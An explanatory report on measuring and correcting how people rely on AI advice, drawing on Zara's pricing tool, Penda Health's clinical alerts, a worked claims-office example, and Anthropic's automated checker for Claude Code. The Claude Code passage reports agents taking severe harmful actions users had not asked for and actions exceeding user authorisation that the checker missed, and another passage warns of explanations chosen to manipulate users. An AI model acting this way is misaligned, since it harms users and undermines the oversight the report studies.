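The fashion retailer Zara had strong evidence that its pricing tool worked, but many managers still didn't follow its advice. The tool recommended price cuts for end-of-season sales, and in a 2008 pilot it raised sales revenue by 5.8%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed managers' decisions over seven sales campaigns between 2010 and 2013. In the first campaign, managers of Zara's own stores set the recommended price 61.0% of the time, and managers of franchises did so 46.4% of the time.

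When managers departed from the tool's advice, they more often set a lower price than a higher one. Before they had the tool, they usually cut prices if the current rate of sales would leave stock unsold at the end of the campaign. The tool was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Managers seem to have kept using their old rule, since they were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the advice for each extra week a product would take to sell out.

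Workload had opposite effects on the two groups. With each additional price to set within a group of products, own-store managers were 2.6 points more likely to depart from the advice, while franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely, though the franchise effect was only weakly significant. Own-store managers may have returned to their old habit of merging prices to simplify the job, while franchise managers may have left more of the work to the tool. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) advises companies to simplify managers' choices because most departed from the advice more often when overloaded, but the franchise result suggests that overload can also lead people to accept more advice.

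Zara then changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it began to show managers their sales revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no significant effect on how often they followed the tool. A year later, Zara added each manager's figure from the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 points relative to that of managers at Zara's own stores.

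The franchise managers who had followed the tool least increased their adherence by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. Some of this convergence was probably regression to the mean, but that would not explain why adherence rose overall.

Zara made each change for all managers at once, so the 9.5-point estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Own-store managers had also helped design the changes. Revenue improved over the same years, but the study did not test whether each departure from the advice was a mistake. It also could not measure how often managers already had the recommended price in mind.

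### Why results can persuade when reasons do not

A reason for a recommendation helps only if the user accepts the goal behind it. Suppose Zara's tool had advised against a price cut and displayed the reason, that demand was likely to hold up. A manager who wanted to clear the shelves could believe this and still cut the price. Showing managers their revenue directed their attention to the company's actual goal, and they could judge whether the figure was good or bad by comparing it with last year's.

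Results also give users evidence that is independent of the tool's explanations. Employees at Tapestry overruled an interpretable model after making up stories about how it had gone wrong. Results collected over many decisions are harder to dismiss this way, and they let users weigh a few memorable errors against the whole record. However, Zara did not test reasons for individual prices, so its experience is not a direct comparison of the two approaches.

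The claims office audits only about three overrides per handler per month, too few to assess each handler, so it would have to give feedback to the whole team. It could show them that 24% of overrides on routine claims were correct, compared with 60% on difficult ones. This would give handlers a reason to override less often on routine claims and to keep overriding on difficult ones.

### Unresolved warnings at Penda Health

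Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner who is not a medical doctor. In February 2024 it introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a patient's record when a clinician clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months.

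The researchers also spoke to 42 staff. Seven described early scepticism or fear, including fear of being replaced by the tool. Staff said repeated training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool changed their minds. There was no comparison group, so the study can't show how much the training contributed. Some clinicians had good reason to be cautious, because the tool sometimes recommended drugs that were unavailable in Kenya, and it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

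Even as use grew, clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, so an overconfident clinician might never see a warning. Penda's second version therefore checked every record in the background. It showed green for no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a serious problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert, which included a reason and a suggested action, but could then carry on without changing anything.

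*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who saw these alerts with 49 who did not. Penda measured the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red when the tool last checked it. It could calculate this for both groups because the tool also logged the alerts it would have shown the second group.

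At first, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the alerts were making little difference. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may not have seen the alerts, may not have read them, or may have chosen not to act on them. Penda found that the tool was often too slow to be useful and that some clinicians completed their notes after the patient had collected the medicine.

Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who did not. The alerts had included reasons from the beginning, so reasons alone had not been enough. But Penda made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the feedback. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse towards the end, which the average would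 have hidden.

An unresolved alert did not always mean that the clinician had made a mistake. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final diagnosis alert was red, compared with 21% where it was green, so the diagnosis alerts were informative. For choices of diagnostic tests, however, the error rate was about 30% whether the final alert was red or green, so pressing clinicians to clear every red alert about tests might have wasted their time.

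Overall, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI supplied the language model and funded the study, and staff from OpenAI and Penda wrote the paper.

In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 284 cases.

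At least 150 of the 232 alerts that clinicians ignored contained good advice, even if all 82 alerts that the experts did not rate as safe and appropriate were among those ignored. The number of unjustified decisions is less certain, because experts often disagree about such cases. In the earlier study, pairs of physicians showed only fair agreement on whether a visit contained an error.

Advice can also be correct but unnecessary. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says the tool's recommendations are rarely wrong but help only about half the time. A system owner who counts every ignored alert as a missed benefit will overestimate how much could be gained if users followed the advice more often.

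The trial found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool, but no significant change in how often treatment failed. The 23% decrease in failures reported by Michigan Public is a statistically adjusted estimate that could be due to chance. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%). Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, said that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. An organisation where bad outcomes are rare will therefore usually have to judge overrides by expert review rather than by outcomes.

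### When discretion adds value

Human judgment can add information that an algorithm lacks, as the college advising programme at Georgia State University suggests. Its advisers saw an algorithm's risk warnings but chose for themselves how to help. After four years, their students' grades averaged 0.16 grade points higher than the comparison group's, and they had earned six more credits. After six years, more of them had graduated.

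Schechtman and colleagues tested whether advisers were using information that the algorithm did not have. They compared students who looked alike in the algorithm's data and checked whether the help an adviser chose was related to how the students later did. If it was, the adviser may have noticed something that the data left out. They found this relationship for five kinds of help, and estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly "expertly targeted". Advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances.

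The test can't prove that the advisers' judgment improved results, because they might have offered a certain kind of help to students who would have done well anyway. The advisers were also deciding how to respond to warnings, which is not quite the same as overriding a recommendation. But the study gives good reason to think that experienced staff sometimes know things that would justify departing from the algorithm's advice.

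A falling override rate may therefore mean that people have stopped using what they know. When the rate at the claims office fell from 26.0% to 11.3% between months 1 and 6, the number of correct overrides halved.

The office should also ask handlers to record why they override the tool, and one of the options should be that they relied on information that is not in the file. Otherwise, an auditor who sees only the file may count a sound decision as a mistake.

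## Deciding what to change, and who must act

The claims office can now count the wrong recommendations that handlers follow, the right ones they reject and the planted errors they catch, but it still needs a rule for when to act. If over-reliance rises from 40% in month 1 to 46% in month 2, the change could be chance or the start of a trend, and a manager who likes the tool will be tempted to call it chance. The office can avoid arguing over which it is by setting its limits for action before the results come in.

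### Limits for over-reliance and under-reliance

A control chart plots a measure month by month between two limits that chance alone would rarely cross. The usual limits lie three standard errors either side of a baseline:

- Limits = baseline ± 3 × √[baseline × (1 − baseline) ÷ number of cases]

In month 1, handlers followed 40% of 150 wrong recommendations. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 150) = 0.04, so limits set three standard errors from 40% are 28% and 52%. If nothing changes, a month's rate will fall outside these limits by chance only about once in 30 years. If this over-reliance rate rose by 6 percentage points a month, the chart would raise an alarm in month 4, at 58%, two months before the rate reached 70%.

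The same formula gives limits of 16% and 24% for under-reliance, which began at 20% of 850 right recommendations. By month 6 it was 8%, well below the lower limit. The office should welcome that fall but still look for its cause, because under-reliance also falls when handlers accept every recommendation.

A baseline from a single month could be wrong by 8 points. Averaging the first three months would reduce the sampling error, but handlers' behavior was already changing, so the baseline would be 46% and the alarm would come a month later. Auditing 3,000 claims in month 1 instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin of error to less than 5 points without this delay.

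Control limits are also slow to reveal small changes. If over-reliance rose to 45% and stayed there, the chart would take about two years on average to show it. A second trigger, such as two months out of three above 48%, would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

Crossing a control limit shows that something has changed, but the office needs a separate limit, based on its costs, to judge whether the new level is acceptable. If following wrong advice costs $200, each point of over-reliance costs $300 per 1,000 claims. By month 6, faster reviews had saved $2,000 and fewer rejections of good advice had saved $1,020, which together would offset about 10 more points of over-reliance. An office that expected those savings could set its over-reliance limit at 50%. A point of under-reliance costs $85, so the office could leave a wider margin for it and act at, say, 30%.

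Someone must also have the power to act when a measure crosses a limit, for example by lowering a quota or withdrawing the panel. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against assigning responsibility to a manager who neither understands the system nor can change it.

### Reviewing every change to the model or screen

A new model makes different mistakes, and if they are harder to spot, over-reliance will rise even though handlers check as carefully as before. The office should therefore review its measures and start a new baseline after every change to the model, the panel or the rest of the screen.

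Planted errors can be used to compare the old chart with the new one, because they come from closed claims whose difficulty stays the same. If over-reliance jumps after an update but handlers catch as many planted errors as before, the new model's mistakes are probably harder to detect. If the catch rate falls too, handlers are probably checking less. When the panel's layout changes, the office has to put the saved reasons into the new layout, or handlers will recognise the planted claims immediately.

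Even a small change to the screen deserves a review. A new button that accepts twenty recommendations at once could change reliance more than a new model would. The office can double its audit for the first month after a change and check again after three months, when any novelty has worn off.

### Matching responses to findings

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists more than 20 ways to help people oversee AI but doesn't test them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on oversight is either controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual arguments. An office that adopts any of these measures should therefore treat it as a trial, with a comparison group where possible.

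| Finding | Possible response | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers read the reasons but still miss errors | Make the reasons easier to check | Good, for tasks where users can see whether the answer is right |
| Handlers with low trust reject good advice | Show supporting reasons only when trust is low | Promising, but from short experiments |
| Handlers with high trust follow wrong advice | Show reasons for doubt, or force a pause | Promising, but from short experiments |
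| Handlers adopt the tool's answer before thinking | Ask for a first judgment | Mixed |
| Handlers don't know how their decisions turn out | Give feedback on results | Encouraging, but no workplace study isolates its effect |
| Handlers catch fewer errors late in the day or when busy | Add breaks, rotate reviewers or lower quotas | Some evidence of the decline, little on the remedies |
| A trial finds that the panel does no good | Remove it from the screen | The office's own trial |

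Handlers at the claims office mainly need help spotting doubtful recommendations, so the best first change is to make recommendations easier to check, which helped people reject wrong answers in the circuit board and maze experiments. The panel could, for example, show the repair bill beside the car's registration document, so that a handler would notice parts billed for a different model.

### Adapting explanations to trust

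*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports experiments on adapting explanations to a user's level of trust. The results show why a panel that is always open may be a poor choice. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

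The adaptive version showed supporting explanations when trust was below 5 and opposing ones when it was above 8. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used a real language model to help 60 people with science questions. These were the results when participants had first disagreed with the model:

| | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
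| Wrong advice followed, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In the experiments with the simulated AI, supporting explanations worked less well when participants saw them every time, and they made doctors' final decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop believing any of them.

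Participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering when a supporting explanation appeared, so part of the benefit may have come from slowing them down. The comparisons at low and high trust are also less reliable than the random assignment suggests. An explanation can change a person's later trust, so the moments of low trust in one group may differ from those in the other.

Copying the method at work would be difficult. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which claims handlers can't do all day. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, but the estimates from their five methods had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.51 with people's ratings in new sessions. Participants also learned each correct answer immediately, which handlers rarely do.

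The office could adapt the panel to the kind of claim instead. Handlers overestimate the tool's accuracy by 20 points on difficult claims and slightly underestimate it on routine ones, so the panel could give reasons for doubt on difficult claims and supporting reasons on routine ones. Nobody has tested this version. The office should tell handlers that the panel changes and why, since a system that selects its reasons to influence people could also manipulate them. Srinivasan and Thomason likewise recommend telling users when an assistant models their trust.

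### Pauses and first judgments

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) popularised "cognitive forcing" in AI assistance, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. They found that it reduced over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may like such systems less.

Srinivasan and Thomason later tested a ten-second pause after the AI's answer appeared, used only when trust was high. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance on the AI for science questions. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message before the answer that the AI was "thinking" did not help. A delay seems to help when people have something to examine and a reason to doubt it.

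A ten-second pause on each of 1,000 claims would cost the claims office about $167 of handlers' time. It would pay for itself if it stopped handlers from following one wrong recommendation, which costs $200. But the experiments lasted only 30 problems, and handlers who face a pause a thousand times a month may learn to look at something else until it ends. The office should test the catch rate again after several months.

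Asking users for a first judgment should prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people making pretrial decisions anchored on a risk score, which did not make them more accurate. But the evidence that answering first solves the problem is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy when people answered first, and in Berger and colleagues' data, people who had already answered often refused to switch to a better answer.

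The office could therefore ask for a first judgment only on difficult claims, where a second opinion is most needed. If it did so on a random half of those claims for three months, it would have about 105 audited wrong recommendations in each half. The margin of error would be about 13 points, so the trial could detect only a large benefit.

Another option is to ask handlers for a written reason when they agree with the tool as well as when they disagree. If only overrides need a reason, agreement becomes the easier choice. Asking for reasons on a random tenth of agreements would reduce that imbalance without doubling the paperwork.

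### Feedback, rotation and removal

Showing people their results can change their behaviour, as Zara's experience with revenue figures suggests. Yu and colleagues recommend showing code reviewers how their approval rate has changed, along with the defects later found in code they approved. Reviewers need the defect figure because they can't tell from a rising approval rate alone whether the rise is a problem. Yu and colleagues also recommend a second inspection after a long run of approvals, and rotating reviewers so that none handles too much of the agents' code. Their study didn't test any of these recommendations.

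A long run of acceptances doesn't necessarily mean that a handler is missing errors. A handler who caught every error would still accept 85% of the tool's recommendations, and would produce a run of at least 20 acceptances about six times in 1,000 claims. A run of at least 50 would occur only about once in 22,000 claims, so it is a better reason to inspect a handler's work.

Rotation makes the most sense if planted errors show that attention fades during a shift. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would also keep their skills in use. But if handlers miss errors because the quota leaves four minutes per claim, moving them to another desk with the same quota won't help.

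Sometimes the best response is to remove the explanation. Suppose a trial found that the panel made handlers follow both right and wrong recommendations 4 percentage points more often. Accuracy would rise, but the office would save only $340 on good advice and lose $1,200 on bad advice. If the panel also took 15 seconds to read, that time would cost another $250. The office should then take the reasons off the handlers' screen but keep them in the file for customers' questions and appeals. It should remove them for a random half of the staff first, because some handlers may have come to depend on them.

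### Automating review or redesigning it

If people still approve dangerous actions even with a better approval screen, an organisation can have software check the actions or redesign the work around what people can do. Anthropic chose a software check for its coding agent, Claude Code. On 14 August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a separate model reviews actions that could do damage and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

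For its best evidence, the company gave the automated check the same planted commands that its 1,053 testers saw. The testers blocked 13.6% of them and the check blocked 89%. The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed. Using both would have caught just 89.6%. The check also performed as well late in a session as at the start.

Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their mode, possibly according to the task, and because a model graded the harm.

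The planted commands were obvious, and the check does worse on subtler ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A careful user knows what they consented to, and the company concedes that the switch is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

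Mitchell and colleagues argue that low catch rates result from how companies design agents. An agent repeatedly asks for approval, produces more text than anyone can read, and leaves its user with little to do between prompts. Over time, this wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They propose asking people for fewer and more important decisions, grouping related actions into one review, planting errors to test attention, and no longer rewarding reviewers for volume.

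The paper's strongest argument is that careless approvals could distort training, since developers often use approvals as a sign that a model did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and make the next model's mistakes harder to catch. Replacing the reviewer with software doesn't remove this risk if developers still learn from careless approvals elsewhere. The paper describes a possible feedback loop but does not demonstrate it in a deployed system.

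Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that judging a web page is much easier than following an agent through a plan while it acts. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because users rarely study them in detail. However, they have no test showing that their redesign would bring human reviewers anywhere near 89%.

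The two approaches overlap. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. For routine commands, the evidence favours automation over the kind of approval most users now give. But people have knowledge the software lacks when a decision depends on what the user wants, such as whether to accept a plan. Rare errors are easy to miss, so it is unclear how well people will review the few risky actions that still reach them.

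The claims office could measure this by giving the same planted errors to an automated checker and to handlers with a redesigned screen, and counting how many sound recommendations each rejects. It should also test the checker on the tool's real mistakes from the audit, because a checker built on the same model as the tool might miss the same mistakes.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this kind of monitoring, but it does not expressly require anyone to measure reliance. It divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers, who develop them, and deployers, who use them. The main provisions are Article 14, Article 26 and Article 72, whose current text the European Commission publishes:

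| Provision | Who must act | Main duties | What it says about reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | People must be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system |
| Article 26, use | Deployer | Assign competent, trained people with enough authority and support; monitor the system according to its instructions; keep logs for at least six months | Nothing, unless the provider's instructions call for it |
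| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Nothing directly |

Awareness is a weak standard, since a handler can know about automation bias and still accept a recommendation without reading it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. For example, the deployer sets the quota, which the provider can't see.

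Article 72 could still lead providers to measure what users do. The monitoring data must allow a provider to evaluate whether its system continues to meet the Act's requirements, including the one on oversight, and a provider probably could not do that without evidence of what users do. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which could settle whether providers have to collect this evidence.

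As of December 2026, the oversight and deployer duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

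The claims office should first check whether its tool counts as high-risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* uses routing insurance claims as an example, and advises organisations to keep an approved note of why a system is or isn't high-risk. It adds that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. An organisation also needs a named reviewer, a trigger for stepping in and a route for escalation. A control limit could be the trigger.

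US law is no more specific about reliance. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on those recommendations. The condition does not cover whether clinicians actually carry out that review. The White House's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 required federal agencies to provide monitoring, staff training and human oversight for high-impact AI, but not to measure reliance.

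### What monitoring costs

The logs that reveal over-reliance also record when each handler works, hesitates and takes a break. Mitchell and colleagues call this workplace surveillance, and warn that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. Consent offers handlers limited protection, because people who depend on a job can't easily refuse. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but does not require their consent.

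The office can limit the intrusion by agreeing with staff what it will collect and why, keeping the list that links codes to names away from managers, and not using the data in appraisals. It still needs the codes so that it can follow each person's decisions over time. It also has to decide how long to keep the logs. Six months would be too short to compare a handler's first month with the twelfth, but the office could delete the detailed records of clicks and keep monthly totals for longer.

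Staff also learn to satisfy any measure that affects them. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Handlers who are told to spend longer on reviews can leave files open while they do something else. If managers demand more overrides, a handler can reject 15% of recommendations at random, and 85% of those rejections will be mistakes.

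Pairs of measures are harder to game than single ones. A handler can lower over-reliance by rejecting all of the AI's advice, but under-reliance will then rise to 100%. Random audits also help, because handlers don't know in advance which claims will be audited.

The supplier and the office each hold only part of the data. The supplier knows which model version produced a recommendation and may record clicks on the panel, while the office knows what handlers decided and what the auditors found. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so the two should agree in their contract on what data to exchange. The supplier could agree to notify the office of every update and provide a copy of each explanation as displayed.

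In return, the office could send a monthly table that counts claims by difficulty, the recommendation, whether it was right and whether the handler followed it. The table would contain only 16 numbers and no names or claim files, although the office should combine any count small enough to identify a customer with another count. If ten similar offices did the same, the supplier would have data on about 1,500 wrong recommendations a month, and its control limits would lie about 4 points from the baseline instead of 12. It could then see much sooner whether a new explanation had made users across the offices more willing to accept wrong recommendations.
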